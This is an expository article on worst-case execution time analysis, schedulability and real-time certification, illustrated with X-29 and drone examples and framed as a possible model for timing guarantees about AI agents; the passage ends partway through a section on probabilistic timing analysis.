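# Worst-Case Execution Time Analysis and Real-Time Certification as Models for Guarantees about AI Agents

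## What does it mean to guarantee that a program finishes on time?

A real-time system is a computer system that must compute correct results and deliver them by set deadlines. Flight controls and railway signals depend on such systems. Where a late result could be dangerous, engineers try to show before the system enters service that no result will be late. Their argument has several stages, from the physics of the machine to the paperwork of certification, and each stage rests on its own assumptions.

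The X-29, an experimental American jet that flew from 1984 to 1992, depended on such an argument. Its forward-swept wings and its canards (fairly large control surfaces close in front of the wings) together made the airframe so unstable that no pilot could have held it steady unaided. According to NASA's *X-29 Advanced Technology Demonstrator Aircraft* (2021), computers sensed the aircraft's attitude and speed and sent its control surfaces up to 40 commands each second. At the full rate, that is one command every 25 milliseconds (ms).

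Each time a timer fires, a program for this kind of work reads the sensors, computes new positions for the control surfaces, sends them out, and waits for the timer to fire again. Engineers call this a *task*, which is a program, or part of one, that a real-time system runs repeatedly and schedules as a unit. A run's *release* is the moment it becomes ready to start, and the *period* is the interval between one release and the next, here 25 ms. The *deadline* is the time by which the task must produce its result. Designers often put it at the end of the period, so that each command is out before work on the next one begins.

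Deadlines are classified by the consequences of missing them. *Introduction to Real-Time Systems* (Puschner, 2024) calls a deadline *soft* if a late result still has some use, as when a departure board updates a second late. A deadline is *firm* if a late result is useless, as when a video frame is ready only after its slot on the screen has passed. Missing a *hard* deadline counts as a system failure, and Puschner reserves the term for cases where the miss may be catastrophic. A flight-control loop like the X-29's has hard deadlines because an unstable aircraft is lost if it goes uncorrected for long enough. A system with at least one hard deadline is a hard real-time system.

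A program can be fast on average and still miss a deadline. Suppose one computer usually finishes a control calculation in 1 ms but once a day takes 60 ms, and another takes 20 ms every time. The first is much faster on average, but only the second always meets a hard deadline of 25 ms.

### The WCET, the timing bound and the observed maximum

A task's running time varies with its input and with the state of the processor when it starts. Its *worst-case execution time* (WCET) is the longest it can take on a given machine when nothing interrupts it. *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, the standard survey of the field by Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, explains that the WCET is usually unknown because engineers generally can't tell which input and starting state produce the slowest run. If they could, they would only need to time that run. There are too many possible runs to try them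 all.

What engineers can get hold of is one number on either side of the WCET. The *observed maximum* is the longest time they have seen in tests. The *timing bound* is a calculated figure that, they claim, the WCET does not exceed. If the claim is right, then

$$\text{observed maximum} \le \text{WCET} \le \text{timing bound}.$$

The left-hand inequality holds automatically, provided that the tests ran on the same machine and counted only the task's own time, because testing covers only some of the possible runs and may miss the slowest. The right-hand inequality must be established by analysis. Wilhelm and colleagues complain that researchers have blurred these distinctions by also using "worst-case execution time" for the estimates.

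*Period Assignment for Real-Time Cascade Control Tasks Under Stability and Schedulability Constraints* (Hawila, Cucu-Grosjean and Ben Amor, 2025) studies PX4, a drone autopilot, running as nine tasks on a single-core microcontroller while a simulated flight supplies the sensor readings. It lists a "worst-case execution time" for each task, but this is still only the longest time observed, here in five minutes of operation. One task, EKF2, estimates the drone's motion from its sensors and runs every 10 ms, so it runs about 30,000 times in five minutes. The slowest run took 5.315 ms. That figure may well be good enough for the paper's purpose, which is to choose periods that keep the drone stable and flying well, but it does not bound the execution time of later runs.

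Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much that could matter, ignoring the small amount of time spent switching between tasks. The nine tasks share one processor, and the innermost control loop, *rate control*, has the lowest priority, so it waits for the other eight. It needs only 0.17 ms to run. If all nine tasks start together and each takes the time in the list, rate control finishes after 8.9 ms, well inside its 15 ms deadline. But if one run of EKF2 takes 1.2 ms longer than its longest run in those five minutes, rate control still has a little work left at 10 ms. The sensor task and EKF2 are then due to run again and take priority, so rate control is still waiting when its deadline passes.

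A timing bound would protect against this if it were *sound*, meaning never below the true worst case, given the assumptions of the analysis. (Wilhelm and colleagues also use the word "safe".) Soundness alone is easy to achieve, but it is not enough. One hour is presumably a sound bound for EKF2, but it is far too long to be useful in designing a drone. The bound must also be *tight*, meaning close to the WCET. Suppose the WCET of EKF2 were 5.4 ms and an analysis gave 6.6 ms. The drone would meet its deadlines, but an engineer who used 6.6 ms in the calculation above would conclude that rate control could be late, and might buy a faster processor that the drone doesn't need.

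A loose bound wastes hardware, but the engineer can see the waste at the design stage and decide whether to accept it. An unsound bound is worse because it lets through a system that will sometimes be late, and it looks just like a sound one until the slow run happens. Soundness and tightness conflict because an analysis that covers every run without executing every run has to work on a simplified description of the program. Wilhelm and colleagues attribute the gap between the WCET and the bound to the information lost in this simplification. The size of the gap depends on the method, the hardware and how the programmers wrote the software.

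### The chain of a timing guarantee

A sound bound on one program's execution time is not by itself a guarantee about an aircraft. The full argument has five steps: physics sets the deadline, analysis bounds each program's execution time, schedulability analysis combines the bounds, run-time mechanisms handle overruns, and an authority reviews the evidence.

Physics sets the deadline, and the programmer cannot change it. *Dynamics and Controls Flight Testing of the X-29A Airplane* (Gera, 1986) reports that, at the highest aerodynamic load, a disturbance to the bare airframe doubled in 140 ms. At that rate, it grows by about 13 per cent in 25 ms, and would grow more than a hundredfold in a second if the growth continued without correction.

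For the drone, Hawila and colleagues calculate the range of periods over which the aircraft stays stable. The upper limit is around 80 ms for rate control and for *attitude control*, the loop that feeds it, and 120 ms for position control in some combinations. Taken alone, the rate loop would tolerate a period of 750 ms. The limit drops to about 80 ms only once the other two loops depend on it, so an engineer cannot read a deadline off one task in isolation. The same analysis shows how much slack a designer has left. If a task has period $T$, the longest stable period is $T_{\max}$, and the system reuses the last completed result after a miss, then the drone stays stable through

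$$m = \left\lfloor \frac{T_{\max}}{T} \right\rfloor - 1$$

consecutive misses, provided that all other tasks are on time. With a period of 15 ms and a limit of 80 ms, $m$ is 4. The late command in the earlier example would therefore not by itself bring the drone down. The 15 ms deadline is stricter than the physics requires, although flying may get worse well before it becomes unstable.

All of this assumes that the equations describe the real aircraft. Hawila and colleagues use a linearised model, which is accurate only near the flight condition for which they derived it. The X-29 team tested the same assumption about their aircraft by comparing measured stability with predictions as the flights went on. Gera reports a ground rule that any unexpected difference was reason enough to stop extending the range of flight conditions until the team understood it.

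**Analysis bounds each program's running time.** Analysts calculate a timing bound for every task from its code and a *machine model*, a description of the processor's timing. No method can do this for every possible program, because it would also solve the halting problem (determining whether an arbitrary program ever stops), which is provably unsolvable. Real-time programmers avoid this problem by writing in a restricted style. According to Wilhelm and colleagues, real-time programs always terminate, every loop has a limit on its repetitions, and recursion is either forbidden or limited in depth. The bound is guaranteed only if those limits are correct and the machine model matches the chip, so a bound calculated for one processor can't be relied on for another.

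**Schedulability analysis combines the bounds on individual tasks' execution times to show whether every task meets its deadline.** Tasks that share a machine wait for one another, so each task's *response time*, from its release to its completion, including the waiting, must fit within its deadline. For rate control in the drone, the execution time was 0.17 ms and the response time 8.9 ms. The analysis assumes that the individual bounds are sound, that no task runs more often than its designers declared, and that the calculation includes all the ways one program can delay another. It is easy to leave out the delay caused by a program on a neighbouring processor core that competes for the same memory.

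The assumption about how often tasks run is most likely to fail in an emergency. Puschner gives the example of a pipe that ruptures in a nuclear reactor and sets off many alarms at once. Such an event may never occur during testing, and it produces the peak load when the operators most need the system to keep up.

**Designers usually add run-time protection against overruns**, since any of these assumptions may turn out false. They may give a task a *budget*, a time limit after which the system stops it, and a *fallback*, a simpler and trusted program that takes over. This works only if the system detects the overrun early enough and a safe action is still available. An aircraft in flight can't simply stop as a train can, so its computers have to keep providing some minimum of control after a fault.

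The X-29 had this kind of fallback for failed computers, though not specifically for slow ones. It carried three digital flight computers, each with an analog backup. If one digital computer failed, the other two carried on, and if two failed, the whole system switched to analog mode. NASA considers the risk of total failure comparable to the risk of mechanical failure in a conventional system. A backup justifies that confidence only if it works and responds on time, so it needs a timing argument too.

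**An authority reviews the evidence.** People outside the development team examine a civil aircraft's analyses and test results before approving the aircraft. They have to assume that the documents describe the system that will fly, including the compiled program and the processor's settings. They also have to judge the assumptions made in the earlier links, because calculations that rely on those assumptions can't prove them.

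Puschner distinguishes "guaranteed timeliness" from "best effort". For a guarantee, engineers state the load and the faults that the system must withstand, then show by analysis that it meets its deadlines under them. With best effort, they have only probabilistic arguments that it will, even under the stated conditions. He holds that hard real-time systems need guaranteed timeliness, and adds that the guarantee then depends on *assumption coverage*, roughly how far the stated assumptions hold in operation. Even the best timing guarantee therefore applies only if the machine, the load and the faults are as stated.

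### Why the chain interests people who want guarantees about AI agents

An AI agent is also a program on a finite machine, and its environment keeps changing while it computes. Russell and Subramanian use chess as an example in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. A program could in principle find the best move by searching every line of play to its end, but this might take $10^{50}$ times too long, and under tournament rules the program would lose on time. They therefore distinguish computable behaviour, which some program *eventually* produces, from feasible behaviour, which some program on the given machine produces at the right moment. Far fewer behaviours are feasible than computable. This is familiar to engineers who have had to fit a control law into 25 ms, but much of the theory of rational agents had been written as if thinking took no time.

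Their alternative is *bounded optimality*: a program is bounded optimal if it is the best program that a given machine can run in a given task environment. This judges the program together with its machine, just as a timing bound holds for one program on one processor. Russell and Subramanian build their agents from decision procedures whose running times they take as given. On real hardware somebody has to establish those times, and real-time engineers know how to do that. The chain is therefore a natural place to look for a method of certifying agents, because it already connects a claim about software to a physical machine and makes the assumptions explicit.

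The guarantee that a program finishes on time may not fully carry over to AI agents. A time budget seems workable for almost any program, but it is hard to set a limit on every loop when an agent's number of steps depends on what it encounters. Learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of written rules, can also produce a command that arrives on time but is wrong. Which steps in the argument for the guarantee still hold when the program is an agent, and which fail when parts of it are learned?

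## How is an upper limit on a program's running time calculated?

The halting problem rules out a tool that could bound the running time of every program on every input. If such a tool returned a number, the program must stop, and if it correctly reported that no bound exists, the program must run for ever. (A real computer has finite memory, and in principle one could follow it through every state, but a single kilobyte has $2^{8192}$ of them.)

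Kirner and Puschner's *Classification of WCET Analysis Techniques* describes two ways around this. Programmers can use a language so restricted that every program in it is analysable, or they can use an ordinary language and supply *flow facts*, which are statements about how control can move through the code, such as a limit on how often a loop repeats. In practice engineers do some of both. They limit loops and recursion, and they use few computed jumps, whose destinations are worked out as the program runs, because an analyst reading the code may be unable to tell where control goes.

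These rules make the problem solvable, but a program can still have a huge number of paths. A loop that takes one of two branches on each of 10 passes has 1,024 paths through it, and with 100 passes it has about $10^{30}$. *Static analysis* covers all these paths without running the program, by calculating what could happen on any run.

An invented example is a small routine that reads ten sensors in a loop. Each reading goes through either a short branch of code or a longer one that corrects for temperature.

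### From machine code to a map of the program

Most tools start from the executable file rather than the source code, because only the executable shows which instructions the processor will run and at which addresses. The compiler may also have rearranged the programmer's loops. The tool decodes the instructions and groups them into *basic blocks*, stretches of code that control enters only at the top and leaves only at the bottom. It then draws an arrow from each block to every block that could follow it, forming the *control-flow graph*. The sensor routine has five blocks: an entry, a loop header that checks whether any sensors are left, the short branch, the long branch and an exit.

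The control-flow graph may contain paths that the program can never take. The bound remains sound because extra paths can raise it but never lower it. A missing path could make the bound too low, so computed jumps are a problem when the tool can't determine all their possible targets. Some tools recognise the jump tables that compilers generate for multi-way branches, but Wilhelm and colleagues list several that can't handle function pointers in general.

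*Value analysis* then works out which values each register and variable could hold at each point. It usually relies on *abstract interpretation*, a method of executing a program on sets of values instead of single ones. If one branch sets a variable to 2 and another sets it to 8, a simple analysis records the range from 2 to 8 once the branches rejoin. This range contains every value the variable can have there, along with some it can't, such as 5. If the program later takes a branch only when the variable exceeds 10, the tool can delete that branch as an *infeasible path*. The ranges also limit which addresses each memory access can reach. If a table index lies between 0 and 9 and each entry takes four bytes, the access falls within a known stretch of 40 bytes.

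The same ranges help limit how many times a loop can run. Bound-T, a commercial tool originally developed for spacecraft software, looks for a variable that changes on every pass by an amount within a known range that excludes zero. If the variable starts at 0, grows by 1 to 3 on each pass, and the loop ends when it reaches 30, there are at most 30 passes. In the sensor routine, the counter starts at 0 and goes up by 1 on each pass, and the loop ends at 10. The body therefore runs 10 times and the header 11 times, because the header runs once more when no sensors are left.

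If the analysis can't find a limit on the number of times a loop repeats, the user has to supply one. This often happens when the loop goes through a data structure that changes while the program runs. Without a limit for the loop, the analysis can't calculate an upper bound on the program's running time.

### The cost of each block

On older processors, one could look up each instruction's duration in the manual and add them up. On a modern processor, the duration depends on what ran before, largely because of the *cache*, a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data and instructions. An access is a *hit* if the cache holds the data or instruction needed. Otherwise it is a *miss* and must go to main memory, which can take many times longer.

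Cache analysis tracks what the cache could contain at each point in the program. Suppose one section of the cache holds four *lines* (blocks of memory) and evicts the one used least recently. Each line then has an age from 0 (just used) to 3 (next to be evicted). Analysts ask three questions about each line.

*Must analysis* finds which lines are certainly in the cache. It records the highest age each line could have reached, and an access to any line still within the age limit will be a hit. Where two paths meet, it keeps only the lines present on both, each with the higher of its two ages.

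*May analysis* identifies which lines could be in the cache. It tracks each line's lowest possible age and, where paths meet, keeps any line that could be present on either path. An access to a line it has ruled out is certainly a miss.

*Persistence analysis* checks whether a cache line, once loaded, can be evicted before the loop ends. If it can't, the line causes at most one miss each time the program enters the loop, however many times the loop repeats.

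The sensor loop shows why persistence needs its own analysis. Its header loads the number of sensors from memory on every pass. The cache line holding that number may be absent on the first pass, but it is present on every later one if nothing in the loop evicts it. Two paths meet at the header, one from the loop's entry and one back from its body, and must analysis keeps only lines that are sure to be cached on both. It therefore drops this line and treats all 11 loads as possible misses, while persistence analysis allows for only one miss.

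This analysis is easiest when the cache always evicts the least recently used line. The Motorola ColdFire 5307 and the PowerPC 750 and 755 use cheaper approximations to that rule, which make the contents of their caches harder to predict. Wilhelm and colleagues report that the developers of aiT, a commercial tool from the German company AbsInt, had to adapt their analysis for these processors.

The processor also uses a *pipeline*, which starts an instruction before the previous one has finished, so the time a block takes is not the sum of the times of its instructions. Pipeline analysis begins each block with every state the pipeline could be in, such as which arithmetic units are busy and which instructions are waiting. It steps each state forward to the end of the block, following every possibility when the next step depends on something unknown. It then uses the time of the slowest outcome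 as the time for the block.

The upper limit can still be very loose if it uses a single worst-case time for each block. Wilhelm and colleagues give the example of a loop with 100 passes in which one pass takes the worst-case time and the other 99 take half as long. Assuming the worst-case time for every pass gives almost twice the true total. Tools therefore often analyse the same block separately in different contexts, for instance on the first pass of a loop and on the later ones. This tightens the bound but makes the analysis take longer.

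### The longest path as an integer program

Suppose the analysis gives 30 cycles for the entry of the sensor routine, 5 for the header, 20 for the short branch, 50 for the long branch and 15 for the exit. Assume for now that the header's load always hits the cache. What is the longest the whole routine can take?

The usual method is called *implicit path enumeration*. It gives up tracing the paths and asks only how many times each block can run. Let $x$ with a label stand for the count of each block. The bound is the maximum of

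$$30x_{\text{entry}} + 5x_{\text{head}} + 20x_{\text{short}} + 50x_{\text{long}} + 15x_{\text{exit}}$$

over all whole-number counts that satisfy

$$x_{\text{entry}} = x_{\text{exit}} = 1$$

$$x_{\text{head}} = x_{\text{entry}} + x_{\text{short}} + x_{\text{long}}$$

$$x_{\text{head}} = x_{\text{short}} + x_{\text{long}} + x_{\text{exit}}$$

$$x_{\text{head}} \le 11\,x_{\text{entry}}.$$

The first line requires the routine to start and end once. The next two require control to enter the header exactly as often as it leaves, which is called conservation of flow. In general the method also needs a count for each arrow in the graph, but it doesn't here because each branch has only one way in and one way out. The last line is the loop limit. Without it the maximum would be infinite, because the flow equations allow any number of trips round the loop.

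A problem of this form is an *integer linear program*, and standard solvers exist for it. Here the answer is to take the long branch every time:

$$30 + 11 \times 5 + 10 \times 50 + 15 = 600 \text{ cycles.}$$

Now suppose that only three of the ten sensors need the temperature correction. The analyst adds one line, $x_{\text{long}} \le 3$, and the maximum falls to

$$30 + 11 \times 5 + 3 \times 50 + 7 \times 20 + 15 = 390 \text{ cycles.}$$

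Cache misses are added to the calculation in the same way. If a miss on the header's load takes 40 extra cycles and every load might miss, the calculation gains a term $40m$, where $m$ is the number of misses and $m \le x_{\text{head}}$. This adds 440 cycles, for a bound of 830. If persistence analysis shows that the load can miss only once, then $m \le 1$ and the term adds only 40 cycles. Proving this about one load nearly halves the bound, to 430, with the same code and machine.

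Another way to do this last step is a *structure-based* calculation, which works outwards from the innermost statement, taking the slower side of every choice and multiplying by the number of passes. It would also give 600 for the sensor routine. But Wilhelm and colleagues point out that such a calculation generally can't use an additional fact like "at most three of the ten". Implicit path enumeration can, by treating such facts as further constraints. For example, if two blocks outside any loop run at most once each and can never both run in the same execution, the analyst can require their counts to add up to no more than one.

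Integer programs can, however, take exponentially long to solve. Stopping the solver early and accepting a good solution that may not be the best, as engineers often do in other fields, is unsafe here. The bound is a maximum, so the early result may be below it, and perhaps below the WCET. Allowing fractional counts is safe because it only adds possibilities and so can't lower the maximum.

### When a cache miss makes the program faster

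When analysts don't know whether an access will hit or miss, it seems safe to assume a miss. On some processors this is wrong.

Wilhelm and colleagues describe a case on the Motorola ColdFire 5307 in which a program finishes sooner after a cache miss than after a cache hit. At a conditional branch, this processor guesses which way the program will go and fetches instructions from that side before evaluating the condition. If the guess is wrong and the preceding cache access was a hit, the processor has time to fetch the wrong instructions, which push out of the cache some lines that the program is about to need. After a miss, the processor is still waiting for memory when the condition is settled, so it never makes the wrong fetch.

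Suppose, with invented numbers, that a miss adds 10 cycles and that the wrong fetch after a hit evicts two lines the program soon needs. Starting with a hit then adds 20 cycles, compared with 10 for starting with a miss. An analyst who assumed a miss as the safe choice would underestimate the running time by 10 cycles.

Engineers call this a *timing anomaly*, where the locally slower outcome leads to the faster run overall. Guessing at branches can cause one, and so can an instruction that finishes early. The early finish can let another instruction occupy a shared arithmetic unit first, which delays a third instruction that the rest of the program depends on. In either case, picking the worst outcome at each step does not give the worst total, so a bound calculated this way is unsound.

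The 830-cycle bound for the sensor routine, which adds 40 cycles for every possible miss, is therefore sound only if a hit never makes the program take longer overall than a miss would. If that can't be assumed, the analysis has to follow both outcomes of every uncertain access. With 11 such loads there could be 2,048 combinations, unless many of them lead to the same state and can be merged. Analysts may also have no way of telling which initial state is the worst, so they have to start the analysis with the state unknown.

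Anomalies also rule out separate analysis of the cache and the pipeline. On a processor with a simple pipeline and no anomalies, one can analyse each on its own and combine the results. Heckmann, Langenbach and colleagues (2003) conclude in *The influence of processor architecture on the design and the results* that this is impossible where caches, pipelines and branch prediction interfere with one another. Analysing them together takes more computing time. Wilhelm and colleagues put the analysis of a task on a simple microcontroller at a few minutes, and that of a complex program on a complex processor at about a day.

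### How tight the bounds are in practice

*Computing the Worst Case Execution Time of an Avionics Program*, by Souyris, Le Pavec and colleagues, describes how Airbus began using aiT on two safety-critical programs for a PowerPC MPC755. Both programs consisted largely of small standard pieces of code. On earlier processors, engineers had measured each piece from its worst possible starting state and more or less added up the results. On the MPC755, they could no longer easily identify the worst starting state. They also had to assume, for each piece, that nothing useful was in the cache, which made the total too high to use.

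The first program has nearly straight-line code and runs 24 tasks one after another in a fixed order. Its bounds from aiT were typically about 25 per cent above the longest times the engineers measured. For the second program, which interprets lists of operations from 256 configuration tables, the bounds were about 50 per cent above the measurements. Airbus kept the absolute times confidential but reported that the second program's bounds were within its timing constraints.

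The WCET lies between the measured time and the bound, so the gap between those two figures can overstate how far the bound exceeds the WCET. For the first program, the bound exceeds the WCET by at most about 25 per cent and perhaps by much less. For the second program, Souyris and colleagues attribute at least part of the larger gap to the difficulty of setting up a test that comes close to the worst case.

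Separating these effects requires a program with only one path. Gustafsson and Ermedahl report such a comparison for the ARM7TDMI, a simple processor without a cache, in *Experiences from Applying WCET Analysis in Industrial Settings*. They gave aiT the exact number of times each block ran, so any difference had to come from the model of the hardware. The bounds averaged about 5 per cent above a simulator's times and were never below them. But the simulator is also only a model of the chip, so agreement between the two doesn't show that either is exactly right.

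| Code | Processor | Compared with | Bound is higher by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight program, 24 fixed tasks | PowerPC MPC755 | Measured times | About 25% | Souyris and colleagues |
| Flight program driven by 256 tables | PowerPC MPC755 | Measured times | About 50% | Souyris and colleagues |
| Benchmarks with a single path | ARM7TDMI | Simulated times | About 5% on average | Gustafsson and Ermedahl |
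| Several industrial case studies | Processors without a cache | Measured times | Mostly 5–15% | Wilhelm and colleagues |

Better methods have not always produced tighter bounds. Wilhelm and colleagues compare three studies. In 1995 Lim and colleagues reported an overestimation of 20 to 30 per cent on a machine where a cache miss took 4 cycles. The overestimation was 15 per cent, with a miss taking about 25 cycles, in the avionics work that Langenbach, Heckmann and colleagues describe in *An abstract interpretation-based timing validation of hard real-time avionics software* (2004). For the Airbus programs of 2005, where a miss took between 60 and 200 cycles, the survey gives 30 to 50 per cent, which differs slightly from Airbus's own figures. The tools had improved a great deal, but each thing they could not prove now added many more cycles to the bound. The 11 uncertain loads in the sensor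 routine would add 44 cycles to 390 if each took 4 cycles, and 2,200 if each took 200.

Many of these results come from people who build or buy the tools, which is a reason for caution. An AbsInt employee co-wrote the Airbus study, for example. The *WCET Tool Challenges* were an attempt at a more independent comparison. Tan describes the first one in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Tool Challenge 2006*. She tested the registered tools herself, with some help from their developers, in up to three rounds: one with no hints from the user, one with just enough hints for the tool to finish, and one with the best hints that she and the developers could devise. Some tools failed on certain programs in the first round.

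Five tools had registered, for processors ranging from an 8/16-bit Renesas microcontroller to the PowerPC 565. Two tools might therefore give different bounds for the same program because of the processor, the compiler or the quality of the analysis. Some of the processor models were also idealised. SWEET, a Swedish research tool, modelled an ARM9 in which every memory access took one cycle, so its bounds are sound only for a chip with memory that fast.

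*WCET Tool Challenge 2011*, by von Hanxleden, Holsti and colleagues, reports on the challenge, which had ten tools and two suggested processors, an ARM7 and the more complex PowerPC MPC5553/5554. The programs came from a satellite instrument that counts impacts of space debris, a small drone's autopilot and a Daimler control system for trucks. The organisers suggested switching off the part of the ARM7 board that speeds up memory access, because it made the timing much harder to analyse. Even so, the paper concludes that fully automatic analysis was not yet possible for most real programs.

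### What a sound bound still depends on

Writing the user's hints, or *annotations*, is a large part of the work. Gustafsson and Ermedahl had students analyse system calls in a commercial real-time operating system. Routines of only 78 to 143 instructions needed between 10 and 33 annotations each. Many loops depended on data structures that change in operation, and the students had to understand the code in depth and talk to its designers to find the limits of those loops.

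At Airbus, engineers had to annotate the same operation repeatedly. The first program looked up sines and cosines in a table, using an index calculated from a floating-point number. aiT did not analyse floating-point arithmetic, so it could not determine which part of memory the program would read, and the engineers had to supply the table's address range. The code generator had inserted a copy of the lookup wherever the program needed it, and each copy required its own annotation, so the engineers wrote a second generator to produce the annotations.

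A wrong annotation can make a bound unsound without any warning from the tool. Kirner and Puschner state that the paths allowed by the flow facts must include every path the program can take. If a technician fits the sensor routine with a fourth sensor that needs temperature correction, the routine can take 420 cycles, but the analysis will still return 390 until somebody changes the annotation. Annotations written for the source code may also become wrong when an optimising compiler restructures the loop they describe.

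Some annotations are accurate but narrow the guarantee. Gustafsson and Ermedahl found that a single bound for every setting of the operating system could be very poor for the settings in actual use. After consulting the designers, they assumed typical settings instead and left out error-handling code. This is a reasonable way to learn about normal operation, but the resulting figure doesn't cover how long the system takes when an error occurs, which may be when the deadline matters most in a safety-critical system.

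The bound also depends on the machine model. The model can be simpler than the chip, but it must never underestimate how long the chip could take. It has to cover the memory and buses as well as the processor. On the Airbus board, for example, memory refreshes and the input/output controller both took cycles from the processor at times unrelated to the program. Wilhelm and colleagues report models of 3,000 to 11,000 lines of C code, and complain that chip makers generally don't disclose enough about their designs for outsiders to build such a model and check it safely.

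Engineers can test the model by comparing its predictions with what the hardware does. Airbus planned to record real runs with a logic analyser, which captures the signals on the board, and to check that each one was among the possible runs in aiT's analysis. In 2005, most of this validation had yet to be done. Souyris (2010) reports in *WCET Computation of Safety-Critical Avionics Programs* that Airbus had been using static analysis for its flight-control software since the A380. He adds that analysis can't solve the problem alone, and that engineers must design both hardware and software to behave as predictably as possible.

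Such comparisons can reveal an error in the processor model but can't prove that it has none. A machine-checked proof of the analyser would rule out mistakes in the analyser's logic, but it would still assume that the processor model is correct.

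## What can be guaranteed when the processor is too complex to model?

Airbus and its supplier could at least attempt a machine model for a single-core PowerPC. Many newer chips are much harder to model because manufacturers leave a lot of their behaviour undocumented, the processor executes some instructions before it is certain they are needed, and several cores compete for the same caches, buses and memory.

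Engineers may have to find out many hardware details for themselves, such as how main memory is laid out. Memory is divided into *banks* that can work in parallel, but requests to the same bank queue. To bound the delay, an analyst must know which addresses share a bank. Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*, worked this out for four computers by timing pairs of addresses to find those that slowed each other down. On one, Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, each of the eight bits of the bank number was a combination of at least seven address bits. The researchers also couldn't find published timing values for the Orin's memory chips, so they used estimates. Earlier researchers had assumed a simpler layout and, on such machines, greatly overestimated how much data the memory could deliver in the worst case.

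Many modern cores also execute instructions out of order, starting whichever has its inputs ready. If one load finishes a cycle late, the instructions after it may run in a different order. The analysis has to follow every order that could occur, and because of timing anomalies it can't keep only the slowest outcome at each step.

A second core adds *interference*, the delay that one program causes another by using shared hardware. If the sensor routine shares its cache with another core, a program there could evict the line holding the number of sensors between any two passes of the loop. Every load of that number might then miss, so the bound rises from 430 cycles back to 830. An analyst could try to work out which evictions are possible, but tasks on the other cores can start at many different times relative to the sensor routine. *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on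 Multicore Systems* (2025) says that this can make the analysis too large to be practical.

### How much one core can slow another

Giving each core its own part of the shared cache stops programs from evicting each other's data, but they can still slow each other down. Valsan, Yun and Farshchi (2017), in *Addressing Isolation Challenges of Non-blocking Caches for Multicore Real-Time Systems*, tested this on five sets of four cores in four ordinary computers. They ran small synthetic programs and standard benchmarks, each on its own core with its own quarter of the cache, while the other cores ran programs that used memory heavily. The test program ran up to 21 times slower than it did alone, even though almost all of its memory accesses were cache hits.

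They attribute this to a small set of registers that track the shared cache's outstanding misses. When all the registers are full, the cache stops accepting requests, even for data it already holds, because it can't distinguish a hit from a miss without a lookup. A program that never misses in the shared cache can therefore be delayed by misses from programs on other cores. They measured how many misses each type of core could have in progress, and how many the shared cache and memory could handle.

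| Core type | Misses in progress, one core | Four cores together | Limit of the shared cache and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARM Cortex-A7 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| ARM Cortex-A9 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| ARM Cortex-A15 | 6 | 24 | 11 |
| Intel Nehalem | 10 | 40 | 16 |

Only the Cortex-A7, which executes instructions in order, can't exceed the limit. This fits with earlier work. Yun and Valsan's *Evaluating the Isolation Effect of Cache Partitioning on COTS Multicore Platforms* found that partitioning almost completely removed cache interference on an in-order design. Without partitioning, slowdowns reached 103 times. *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore* (2019) reports slowdowns of more than 300 times, with or without partitioning, when the other programs were written to cause as much delay as possible.

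These are extremes, and ordinary programs on other cores slow a task much less. But even a modest slowdown can break a deadline that looked safe. In *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms* (2026), a matrix multiplication ran every 100 ms with a deadline of 30 ms. Alone, it finished well within the deadline in each of 100 runs. When a memory-heavy program ran every 200 ms on another core, the multiplication was slow whenever the two overlapped, and took up to about twice the time allowed. The longest time observed on a multicore chip therefore means little unless the engineers also report what the other cores were doing, and aviation authorities ask about this too.

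### Timing the program on the real chip

Engineers who can't model a chip can still run the program on it and time it. Most of industry estimates execution times this way, according to Wilhelm and colleagues. Testers try inputs they expect to be slow, take the longest time they observe and add a safety margin. Rapita Systems, a British company that sells timing tools, gives 20 per cent as an example.

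Suppose that in every test of the sensor routine, at most six of the ten sensors needed temperature correction, and that the header's load always hits the cache. The observed maximum is 480 cycles, and a 20 per cent margin raises it to 576. If all ten sensors need correction, the routine takes 600 cycles. The engineers could not have learned from the test results that 20 per cent was too little, because they never ran the path that the margin had to cover.

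A larger margin reserves more processing time for each task. If the drone's engineers added 20 per cent to each task's longest observed time, rate control would still be unfinished when higher-priority tasks start again at 10 ms, and in the analysis it would miss its deadline.

It can be hard to know which path a test has run. Gustafsson and Ermedahl describe a study of control software for welding equipment, in which students timed interrupt routines with an oscilloscope. Three lights on the microcontroller were the only indication of the path taken. To get closer to the worst case, they changed some of the program's branch conditions to force it down the path identified as slowest by static analysis.

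*Hybrid analysis* handles untested combinations of branches more systematically. Engineers time short fragments of code between decision points on the real chip, then use path analysis to find the slowest way to combine them. For the sensor routine, a test only has to run the long branch once to show that it takes 50 cycles. The path analysis then counts that branch ten times and arrives at 600 cycles, although no test took that long.

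The hybrid result can still be too low if the tests never triggered a fragment's slowest time. If a rare cache state makes the long branch take 55 cycles, the routine can take 650, but the analysis will still give 600. Testers can't always avoid this, because they may not know which starting state is the slowest. The result can also be too high if it adds up slow fragments that never occur in the same run. Rapita Systems, which sells a hybrid tool, describes hybrid results as neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic, but the method can't prove that a result isn't too optimistic.

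### Reading an unlikely time off a curve

A fixed margin such as 20 per cent has no particular justification. *Measurement-based probabilistic timing analysis* is meant to derive the margin from the measurements instead. It produces a *probabilistic WCET*, which is a time paired with a small probability of exceeding it, such as $10^{-12}$. Despite the name, this is an estimate and not the WCET itself.

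The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood. Jiménez Gil, Bate and colleagues (2017), in *Open Challenges for Probabilistic Measurement-Based Worst-Case Execution Time*, trace its use for execution times to Burns and Edgar in 2000 and set out the usual steps. Engineers time many runs, divide the times into equal blocks and keep the slowest from each block. They check whether these maxima follow one of the curves the theory predicts, fit the curve to them, test the fit, and read off the time for the chosen probability. Some engineers instead keep all times above a threshold and fit a related curve.

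The fitted curve has three parameters. The location $\mu$ marks roughly where the maxima lie, the scale $\sigma$ measures how spread out they are, and the shape $\xi$ determines how quickly very long times become rare. The time that a maximum exceeds with probability $p$ is

$$x_p = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(-\ln(1-p)\right)^{-\xi} - 1\right].$$

When $\xi$ is zero, the curve is called a *Gumbel* distribution and the formula becomes

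$$x_p = \mu - \sigma \ln\left(-\ln(1-p)\right).$$

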